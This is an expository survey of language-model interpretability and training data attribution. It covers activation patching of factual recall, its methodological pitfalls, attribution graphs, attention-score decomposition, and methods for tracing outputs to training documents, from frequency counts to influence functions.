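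In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored an early value at the subject's last token while keeping the later feed-forward layers at that token as they were in the altered run. The early value then lost its effect. Keeping attention as it was in the altered run did not have a similar result. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

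*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces information from the subject of a prompt to the answer. The study used GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple".

Geva and colleagues' main method was to block chosen attention links. For example, to stop the last position from attending to "Music", they masked "Music" for that position in every head of a layer, the same way models mask later tokens. Its share of the attention went to the other tokens. Unlike deleting the word, this leaves other positions free to attend to it, so its information can still reach the last position through them. The information may also have reached the last position in an earlier layer. To limit both effects,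 they blocked each link in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J).

Blocking links from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking links to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. The last position apparently first picks up which attribute of the subject is requested and only later collects information from the subject.

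They multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the matrix that normally produces the final scores, to see what that information was. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens late in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention output in the same way reduced it by less than 30%, so most of the information about the subject was added by feed-forward layers.

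In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer then extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts, meaning that it added to the last position a vector whose highest-scoring token was the model's answer. Feed-forward layers did this for 31.3% of prompts. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than copy the top candidate. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer, the value and output matrices of at least one head already linked a token of the subject to the answer, so some of the factual knowledge is in the attention heads themselves.

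An attention map from a late layer might be brightest on "Music", correctly showing where the head took its information from, but it would not show how earlier layers added facts about the company to that position or how the head turned them into "Apple". The tests also don't support this account in full detail for any single prompt, because the figures are averages over correct answers and reading vectors through the final matrix is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

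### Common errors

Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment to see how much the result depended on the method. They used 145 pairs of prompts and made the altered run by swapping the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise. The clear peak in the feed-forward layers, around layer 16, nearly disappeared. Across their settings, adding noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping did.

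Zhang and Nanda suspect that part of the difference comes from noise putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. Their best evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some attention heads at the end of the prompt copy the right name, and on normal prompts they give it 0.58 of their attention on average. If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", and the heads attend to "John" instead. If noise is added to the second "John", they give 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". The noise disrupted the heads' normal operation as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the original peak was an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping produced the sharper peak.

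A natural altered prompt doesn't remove the problem, because the patched run still combines values from two texts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push internal values outside the range the model normally produces. A patch might then change the output through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work that found such a dormant route when patching part of a vector, and a later paper that disputed how common such routes are.

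The conclusion can also change with the measure. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 27% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. Components that raise the score equally can therefore look decisive or negligible when measured by probability, depending on how likely the token already was. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped prompts, feed-forward effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by the difference in scores.

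Components that work against the right answer can also be hard to find by measuring probability. In the task with the two names, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the altered run, so a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. One such head showed up in the difference in scores but not in the probability. The difference in scores can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and so look helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several measures and checking the two scores separately.

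Patching several layers together can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring feed-forward layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda did the same, they found a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as when they restored each layer separately and added up the effects. Neighbouring layers may produce the effect jointly, so such a peak belongs to the whole group rather than to its middle layer.

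Finally, removing a component can cause others to compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers removed an attention layer, a later layer appeared to take over its function. If a head adds 1.0 to the answer's score and later components make up for 70% of the drop, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda cite 70% as the share found in that research, but argue that the remaining effect is usually still visible.

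When one attention head is removed, the rest of the model may compensate for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports this compensation in several model families on ordinary text. Its size varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss. Part of it comes from the rescaling step before the final scores, which may scale up what remains when a head's output is gone. A small effect from removing one head on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the head was unimportant, and it is worth also checking the head's direct contribution to the score.

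### Do the findings hold for other models?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the restoration test on 17 models, using 100 correctly recalled facts. GPT and Llama models again showed strong effects in early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the strongest effects were in early attention layers.

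A second test gave a conflicting result. When Choe and colleagues restored a value but kept the early attention layers of the Qwen models in their altered state, the effect hardly fell. They thought this test didn't suppress attention enough, and ran a third that set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, which gave results that favoured attention. They may be right about the second test, but setting outputs to zero creates the kind of unnatural state that makes patching results hard to trust. The evidence suggests that Qwen recalls facts differently, which is at least a reason not to assume that an account of GPT-2 fits every model.

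The wording of a prompt can also affect where tracing locates a fact. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) ran the tracing method of Meng and colleagues on three sentences about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL. The method placed the fact in layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These examples were hand-picked, and the results for different wordings tended to fall in a similar region. Benz and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found little relation between the layer identified by tracing and the layer where editing a fact works best.

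Good evidence from GPT and Llama models supports the broad account that early and middle feed-forward layers gather facts at the subject's tokens, and later attention layers move the relevant fact to the last token. The evidence that any single layer stores a particular fact is poor.

### When attention looks the same and the answer differs

A model told not to use a word sometimes uses it anyway. An attention map suggests that this happens because the model attended to the forbidden word and neglected "Do not". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each called for a one-word answer. One version of each prompt forbade the expected word.

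The model broke the rule more often when the forbidden word was more probable without the instruction. With the instruction, the word appeared in 5% of sampled answers if its original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% if it was at least 0.8. But the original probability doesn't fully explain when the model broke the rule. Among the 903 prompts in the top group, the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word for 438 and avoided it for 465.

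Attention barely differed between these failures and successes. At the position where the answer began, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction 0.011 of its attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, averaged over heads and layers. "Do not" got 0.006 in both. Across all prompts, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison with successes. Rana later added it, corrected several other errors, and reran all the experiments.

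The effect of the last six layers, 22 to 27, did differ. For the top group, the table gives the final layer's direct contributions to the forbidden word's score.

| Outcome with the instruction | Feed-forward layer | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the word | +12.4 | −0.8 |
| The model avoided the word | +9.7 | −1.2 |

Without the instruction, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. With it, the feed-forward layer pushed harder towards the word in failures, and attention pushed against it less. The feed-forward difference was about seven times the attention difference. Attention outputs differed although the average attention weights hardly did, so either the heads copied different information, or individual heads attended differently in ways the average hides.

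The final feed-forward layer works on a vector that all earlier components have shaped, so its stronger push may result from something that went wrong earlier. The push alone therefore doesn't show that this layer caused the failures.

Rana also used activation patching, replacing the residual stream at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction. Patching at layers up to 17 had almost no effect, because later layers could still attend to the instruction's tokens. The effect grew in later layers, and patching after the final layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in successful cases. Rana presents this as causal evidence that the late layers carry the instruction's effect.

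The final-layer result was inevitable, however, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. Replacing it reproduces the answer the model gives without the instruction. The more informative result is that the instruction's effect reached the answer position only from about layer 18 on.

In failures, the same patch lowered the word's probability, which Rana reads as a sign that the instruction had made the model more likely to use the word. This result partly reflects which prompts Rana patched. The sample had equal numbers from each level of original probability, but 438 of the 624 failures were at the top level. At that level, the instruction had slightly reduced the word's probability, from 0.94 to 0.86. The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27.2% of all failures, compared with 12.8% of successes. In most failures, therefore, the instruction had too little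 effect rather than making the word more likely.

### Attribution graphs

Activation patching tests one change at a time and doesn't by itself show how the components work together. Attribution graphs map the steps between the prompt and the answer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in two 2025 papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Individual neurons make poor steps in such a graph because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The Anthropic researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made up of learned features. Only a few features are active at any position in the text, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original layers exactly, so the graph includes error terms for the difference.

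To measure the links between features for a given prompt, the method fixes the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values from the original run. Everything that happens between one feature and the next is then addition and multiplication by known numbers. If $f_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{st}$ is the combined strength of all the fixed routes from it to a later feature $t$, the input to $t$ is

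$$h_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{st}$$

leaving out constant terms. Each product $f_s w_{st}$ is one link in the graph. The researchers remove weak links and group similar features to make the graph readable.

In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" leads to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is much stronger evidence than the graph alone because it tests the original model and not just the substitute.

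Such tests can be crude, though. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* notes that some of the Anthropic experiments multiplied features by up to 15, which may well push the model out of its normal range. The Anthropic researchers also said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Graphs of this kind are readable only if each step depends mainly on a few others. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, found some support for this in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 without training a substitute. They ranked all the earlier neurons and attention outputs by their influence on a given neuron, kept a small share from the top and set the rest to their average values. The neuron's activity stayed close to the original. The models' ability to predict text was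 also largely unchanged when they did this in every layer at once, provided they replaced only a moderate share of the inputs.

### Why a head looked where it did

Because the original method fixes the attention weights, it can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. Suppose a Texas feature at "Dallas" has an activity of 3, a head at the end of the prompt gives "Dallas" 0.6 of its attention, and the head's matrices turn one unit of the feature into 0.5 units of input to an "Austin" feature. The link's strength is then 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. The graph shows what passed along the link, but not why the attention weight was 0.6. If the prompt also mentioned Chicago, the main thing to explain might be why the head attended to Dallas instead.

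An attention map has the opposite gap, and neither the map nor the graph explains how the model arrived at the 0.6.

Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The query and key behind an attention score both come from the residual stream, so if the residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of them, with one feature from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. With $f_s$ and $g_t$ for the activities of the two features, $u_s$ and $u_t$ for their vectors, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the query and key matrices, the score is, apart from error and constant terms,

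$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{s,t} f_s\, g_t \left(u_s W_Q W_K^{\top} u_t^{\top}\right)$$

In an invented example, the prompt asks about the state containing Dallas and mentions Chicago in passing. At the end of the prompt, the model has a feature for looking up the city in the question. It has a feature at "Dallas" that marks it as that city, and a feature at both names that marks them as places.

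| Pair of features | Added to score of "Dallas" | Added to score of "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the city × being the city in question | 3 | 0 |
| Looking up the city × being a place | 2 | 2 |

The pair involving places adds 2 to both scores, so it increases the head's attention to cities relative to other words but doesn't affect the ratio between "Dallas" and "Chicago". The pair that identifies the specific city explains why "Dallas" got about 20 times as much attention as "Chicago", because a score difference of 3 multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e^3$. Any explanation of an attention weight therefore has to include the other tokens the head could have attended to.

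The method also attributes each link in the graph to the heads that carried it, so an analyst knows which attention scores to examine. With 100 active features at each position, a single score in a single head breaks down into 10,000 feature pairs, and several heads often carry the same link. Most pairs may be negligible, but the features limit the decomposition, because whatever they fail to capture ends up in error terms that can't be interpreted.

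## Tracing an output to training data

Activation patching can find the feed-forward layers that raise the score of "Warsaw", but it can't show how they came to do so. Training data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour or output. The methods that need the least computation count or search the training text without running the model, and the one that needs the most retrains the model without part of the text. All of them need the training data, which developers often keep private.

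### Counting facts in the corpus

A model that learns facts from text should know a fact better the more often the text mentions it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea on arithmetic. They asked GPT-J to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first number occurs in the model's training corpus. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the products right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the first numbers than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points.

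A person who can multiply does about as well with 23 as with 24, so the gap made Razeghi and colleagues doubt that the model was reasoning. But they made no causal claim, because something else could make a number both frequent and easy, a problem statisticians call confounding. For example, 10 and 20 are common in text and simple to multiply by. One of their tests suggests that difficulty matters. When the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared once the prompt contained eight examples.

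Facts need a different count, because the corpus has to connect two things. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the trivia questions that had around 10 such documents in the corpus, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Counting takes less computation than the methods that follow, but software still needed about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores to find the names in 2.1 terabytes of text.

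The count is also rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question, 27% had something relevant, and the rest had nothing useful. Still, requiring both names made a difference. The number of documents that mention Dante alone, or Florence alone, also predicts accuracy in general, but not for questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

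Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. But they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the check shows that the answers were easy to look up, not that rare facts are as easy to remember as common ones.

Newer tests confirm the link with frequency but show that it is loose for a single fact. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions while referring to the same subjects by different names. Pythia-12B, a model with a public training corpus, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ but called Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, an actor. In a preliminary test of this model, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong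 one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of pairs.

Nishida and colleagues then separated how often the corpus mentions a person or thing under any name from how often it uses the particular name in the question. They measured each count's correlation with accuracy while controlling for the other. For Pythia-12B, the correlations were 0.142 for mentions under any name and 0.074 for the particular name. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they were 0.064 and 0.083. These correlations leave out whatever the two counts have in common, so they understate how well frequency as a whole predicts accuracy. But even the largest, 0.142, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy that the other count leaves unexplained.

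*LMEnt* (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training and found the same general pattern, with exceptions at both ends. The model forgot roughly 5% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times between two checkpoints, and learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times. A high count for "Poland" and "Warsaw" therefore makes it unsurprising that a model knows the capital, but it can't establish why the model gave that answer to a particular prompt, especially when the prompt names another city.

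### What retraining adds

The direct way to deal with confounding is to change the training data and retrain. Kandpal and colleagues took 100 trivia questions at each level of frequency and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, about 30% of the corpus. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the difference between them was small.

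This is good evidence that the documents caused the knowledge. Its weakness is that the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training could have lowered accuracy on those questions too. Testing questions whose documents had stayed in the corpus would show how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

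Retraining can also change how often names occur without deleting a fact. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 163 million parameters to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France has 211.5 million mentions in the OLMo 2 corpus and Brazil has 67.3 million, so a model that picks the name with more mentions would wrongly choose France. It would still answer many other comparisons correctly, because larger countries tend to have more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

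Early in training, the models mostly chose the more frequent name. Later they tended to favour the country that came first or the one that came last, and with enough examples of the task they learned to compare areas. Chan and colleagues then selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally often. Models trained on this text had a much weaker early preference for frequent names and learned the correct comparison sooner. Models trained on ordinary text never lost the preference completely, and remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

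A correct answer can therefore come from frequency rather than from the fact in question, and an accuracy score would not distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has a confounder. Text that mentions Madagascar as often as the United States covers different subjects, which could account for part of the result. They found similar phases in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they did not retrain those models, so they could not show that frequency caused the phases.

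### Matching the wording of an output

Someone explaining an output usually wants to see specific documents, and counts only describe the corpus in general. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that searches an OLMo model's entire training data for passages that repeat the model's wording. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that data contains 3.2 billion documents totaling 4.6 trillion tokens.

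The search is fast because Liu and colleagues sort the corpus in advance. They take every position in the text, treat everything from there onwards as one entry, and put the entries in alphabetical order. Looking up a phrase then works as it does in a dictionary: a few dozen comparisons are enough to find the place where it would stand, and its neighbours there show how much of the phrase the corpus contains. The tool then goes through these steps:

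1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the stretches whose words are jointly least common, up to one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, at random if there are more.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score, by how well they fit the prompt and response as a whole.

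The first three steps took about 4.5 seconds on 98 conversations whose responses averaged 458 tokens. GPT-4o graded the top-ranked documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving them an average of 1.82.

In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool finds the same words in the training data, and a user can open the document that contains them and often the web page it came from. The match shows that the text was available to the model. Liu and colleagues warn that a retrieved document should not be taken as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

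For example, if the model answers "Warsaw" to the Polish prompt, the tool has only one word to look up and would pick ten documents at random from the huge number that contain it. If the model copies "London" from the prompt, the tool would find just as many documents containing "London", even though the answer came from the prompt. Long, unusual stretches of text are better evidence, since a model is unlikely to produce them by chance. Even then, several documents may contain the same words, and the match doesn't show which of them influenced the output.

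A missing match is also weak evidence, because a model can learn a fact from one wording and state it in another. In computer code, renaming the variables is enough to break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on snippets with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat the alternative method on passages of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 points behind on a 100-point score that rewards ranking the true source first, because the renamed variables split long passages into short pieces that many documents share.

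Searching by meaning can find reworded sources. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for instance, describes how a user of Steerling-8B can diagnose an output, retrieve similar training data and then correct the model. But similar documents may share an answer's topic without containing the fact it states, and similarity alone doesn't show what the model learned from them.

### Influence functions

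An influence function estimates how a result would change if one training example were given more or less weight. Unlike counting and matching, it uses the model itself. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, which studied how much a single data point can change a result.

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the model's loss on training example $z$, which is high when the model with parameters $\theta$ predicts that example badly. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the sum of all these losses as small as possible. Now give one example the weight $1 + \varepsilon$ and leave every other weight at 1. If $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the output we want to explain, the influence of $z$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero:

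$$I(z) = \left.\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, so the minus sign gives the direction in which $z$ pushes the parameters. The Hessian $H$ is a table of how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters move, which measures how firmly all the training examples together hold them in place. Dividing by $H$ turns the push into an actual movement, which is small where many examples hold a parameter firmly. Finally, $\nabla f$ converts this movement into a change in the output.

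With this sign convention, a positive influence means that more weight on the example makes the output more probable. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$, so the estimated effect of removal is $-I(z)$. Many papers use the loss on the output instead of its log-probability, which reverses every sign, so readers need to know which convention a list of "most influential" documents follows before they can interpret it. The same formula can measure influence on a single attention head if $f$ describes the head's behaviour.

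The mean of a few numbers is a simple model to try this on. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model has one parameter $\theta$, and the loss on a number $x$ is $(x - \theta)^2/2$. The total loss is smallest at the mean, which is 4. At that point the gradient for 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. Each number contributes 1 to the curvature, so $H = 4$. If we want to explain the mean itself, the influence of 10 is $6/4 = 1.5$. The estimated mean without 10 is therefore $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$, while the actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

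| Number removed | Influence on the mean | Estimated new mean | True new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 4.50 | 4.67 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The ranking and the signs are right, but every estimate is too close to 4 because the formula divides the push by the curvature for all four numbers, although only three remain after the removal. With a million numbers, the error from removing any one would be negligible, but it returns when we remove many at once. In our example, adding the influences of 3 and 10 predicts a mean of 2.75 without them, but the actual mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

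The same problem affects well-known facts. If thousands of documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, each one has very little influence, because the model would still learn the fact from the others. Adding up the individual scores may therefore greatly understate the documents' combined effect. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting all the documents for a question together.

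Language models also don't fit the formula's assumptions well. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss surface has many valleys, so even a small change might lead the model to settle somewhere else. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries, which no one can compute or invert directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) and many later papers use approximations instead. Liu and colleagues still considered influence functions out of reach for trillions of training tokens, so their tool matches text instead.

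### Facts and procedures

Researchers have proposed that factual answers rest on documents that state the fact, while reasoning rests on documents that show how to do something. A model needs text about Warsaw to name it, but could learn to work out the slope of a line from worked examples with different numbers. The title of a study by Ruis and colleagues, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, states the second half of this pattern. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites tracing research which found that the support for knowledge resembled memorisation and the support for reasoning resembled generalisation.

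An influence function could detect such a pattern when text matching would miss it. A worked example with different numbers shares few exact phrases with the output, but training on it may change the parameters in much the same direction as training on the output itself would.

The division has exceptions on both sides. Matlin and colleagues also cite work on tracing facts in which influential documents supported an answer without stating it. For example, a document about other capitals might make the model more likely to name a city after "the capital of". Reasoning can also contain memorised pieces. When an OLMo model solved a competition mathematics problem, Liu and colleagues found one of its calculation steps, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. The frequency of numbers in the training data also affected GPT-J's multiplication much more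 than would be expected if the model had relied purely on a general procedure.

When tracing a factual answer, it makes sense to look first for documents that state the fact. But if an answer required reasoning and we find no document with the same solution, we can infer little about what the model learned from.

### Running the estimate backwards

An influence function normally needs a gradient for every training example. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation by training the model briefly on its own output and checking which training passages this affects. The influence formula gives a reason to expect this to work. Apart from the sign, it multiplies the output's gradient by the training example's gradient, with the Hessian in between, and swapping the two gradients doesn't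 change the product.

The method uses two copies of the model. One takes ten small training steps that make the output more probable, and the other takes ten that make it less probable. An adjustment keeps parameters that matter a lot for the rest of the training data from changing much. The method then computes the loss of every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the size of the difference. The ranking ignores the sign, so it can't show whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

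To compare methods, they gave the original model one training step on the top-ranked passages and measured the percentage change in the output's probability, both with its sign and as an absolute value. They used two small models they had trained themselves, one on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on Project Gutenberg books.

| Ranking method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top passage | Books, top 10 |
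|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| TrackStar (influence) | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Bidirectional | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

The bidirectional method does best with ten passages, but keyword search finds a better single passage on Wikipedia, and search by meaning finds a better one in the books. TrackStar, an approximate influence function, does poorly, but Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of its Hessian approximation that depends on the query, so this is not a fair test of influence functions in general. The measure may also favour their method, since both depend on how strongly training on one text affects the model's prediction of another.

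A small retraining experiment helps with that worry. For four outputs of the book model, Berdoz and colleagues deleted the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages and retrained the model from scratch. Its loss on the outputs was consistently highest when the bidirectional method had chosen the passages. This kind of evidence supports a causal claim, but it is only an encouraging first result because it covers four sentences and a model trained on about 2 million tokens.

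### Tests with planted documents

For an ordinary model, no one knows which document an answer came from, so there is nothing to check a ranking of possible sources against. To create known sources, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They then trained nine existing models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on these articles. If one of the trained models later answers a question about an invented place, it presumably learned the answer from the invented articles.

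Li and colleagues also made it harder to find the source by resemblance alone. They added paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but lack the facts needed for the answer. They left some questions plain and altered others by placing them in a role-play scenario, surrounding them with irrelevant text, phrasing them indirectly, or replacing many of the words according to a code.

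The main score, Recall@10, is the percentage of answers for which a correct source appears among the ten top-ranked documents. The table gives averages over the nine models. For the middle column, Li and colleagues picked the best of eleven search methods separately for each model and type of question, so the comparison is demanding.

| Type of question | Best search method | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
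| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The ranker compares features of the answer, including the model's internal vectors, with features of each document. Li and colleagues trained it on answers with known sources and tested it on answers from other articles. It beat the best search method in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. But it failed on more than four in five indirect questions, and it missed nearly a quarter of the sources even for plain ones. OLMo 2's training data contain almost a million times as many documents as there were invented articles, and no one could supply the known sources needed to train a ranker on them.

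Another method, which needs no training, combines a text search by meaning with a comparison between the model's internal vectors for each document and the answer. It averaged 42.3. Nearly all of its gain came from the text search, though the internal vectors helped more when the words of the question had been replaced.

The test measures whether a method finds a document that contains the answer, but that document did not necessarily cause the model to give it. From Li and colleagues' description, the models apparently trained on the anti-documents too. An anti-document could therefore have strengthened the model's memory of an invented place, yet a ranking that included it would lose points. Similarly, a paraphrase counts as correct even if the model learned the fact from the original. Li and colleagues say that a high rank does not definitively show causation, and they present the method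 as a way to give human auditors a short list of documents to read.

### Two meanings of "responsible"

Even a perfect method would need a definition of "responsible for this output." The phrase could mean that a model retrained without the document would answer differently, or that the document caused this particular model, in the training it actually had, to answer as it did. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers commonly confuse the two.

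The answers differ because a model trains on documents in some order, and later documents tend to have more influence. Suppose documents A and B each add 4 points to the score of "Warsaw" when the model trains on them, and training on the second document halves the points from the first. If A comes first, it contributes 2 points by the end and B contributes 4, so B has twice as much influence on this model's score. But if we train many models on the same documents in random order, each document comes last half the time and contributes 3 points on average, so A and B matter equally for the question about retraining.

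This distinction doesn't arise in the example with the mean, since the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 doesn't depend on their order. An influence function that uses only the finished model treats the order of the training data as if it didn't matter there either. For a language model, that is an approximation, and tracing how A and B affected the actual run requires checkpoints saved during training.

A publisher who claims that a company's model reproduced an article is asking about that particular model. Retraining experiments mostly address a different question, whether a developer should drop the article before the next training run. An answer averaged over many training orders is more useful for that decision. Chan and colleagues, for example, averaged their results over three training runs with different random starting points, which treats anything peculiar to a single run as noise.

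The size of the change to the training data also matters. Matlin and colleagues distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the mix of training data, and warn that an estimate for one doesn't carry over to the others. In the example of the mean, the effect of a slight change in weight predicted 2.5, but actual removal gave 2.

### What attribution is useful for

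Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution is most useful for choosing future training data, and that a ranking of documents is not enough for that. A document that taught an early model the capital of Poland would teach a later one nothing new, while a text that was once too advanced may become useful. They want researchers to find out what made influential documents useful, and then to test whether that property also identifies good training data elsewhere. Each claim along the way needs its own evidence:

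| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These documents contributed to the behaviour | Influence estimates for a stated result and a stated change to the data | Whether the documents would help in later training |
| They contributed because of a certain property | Reading them, and comparing other possible explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
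| The link holds for new cases | Predictions checked on data not used to make them | Whether changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
| Changing the data improves the model | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation behind the change was right |
| The data shaped the model's computation in a certain way | Separately tested links between data, internal components and behaviour | Which data to use next |

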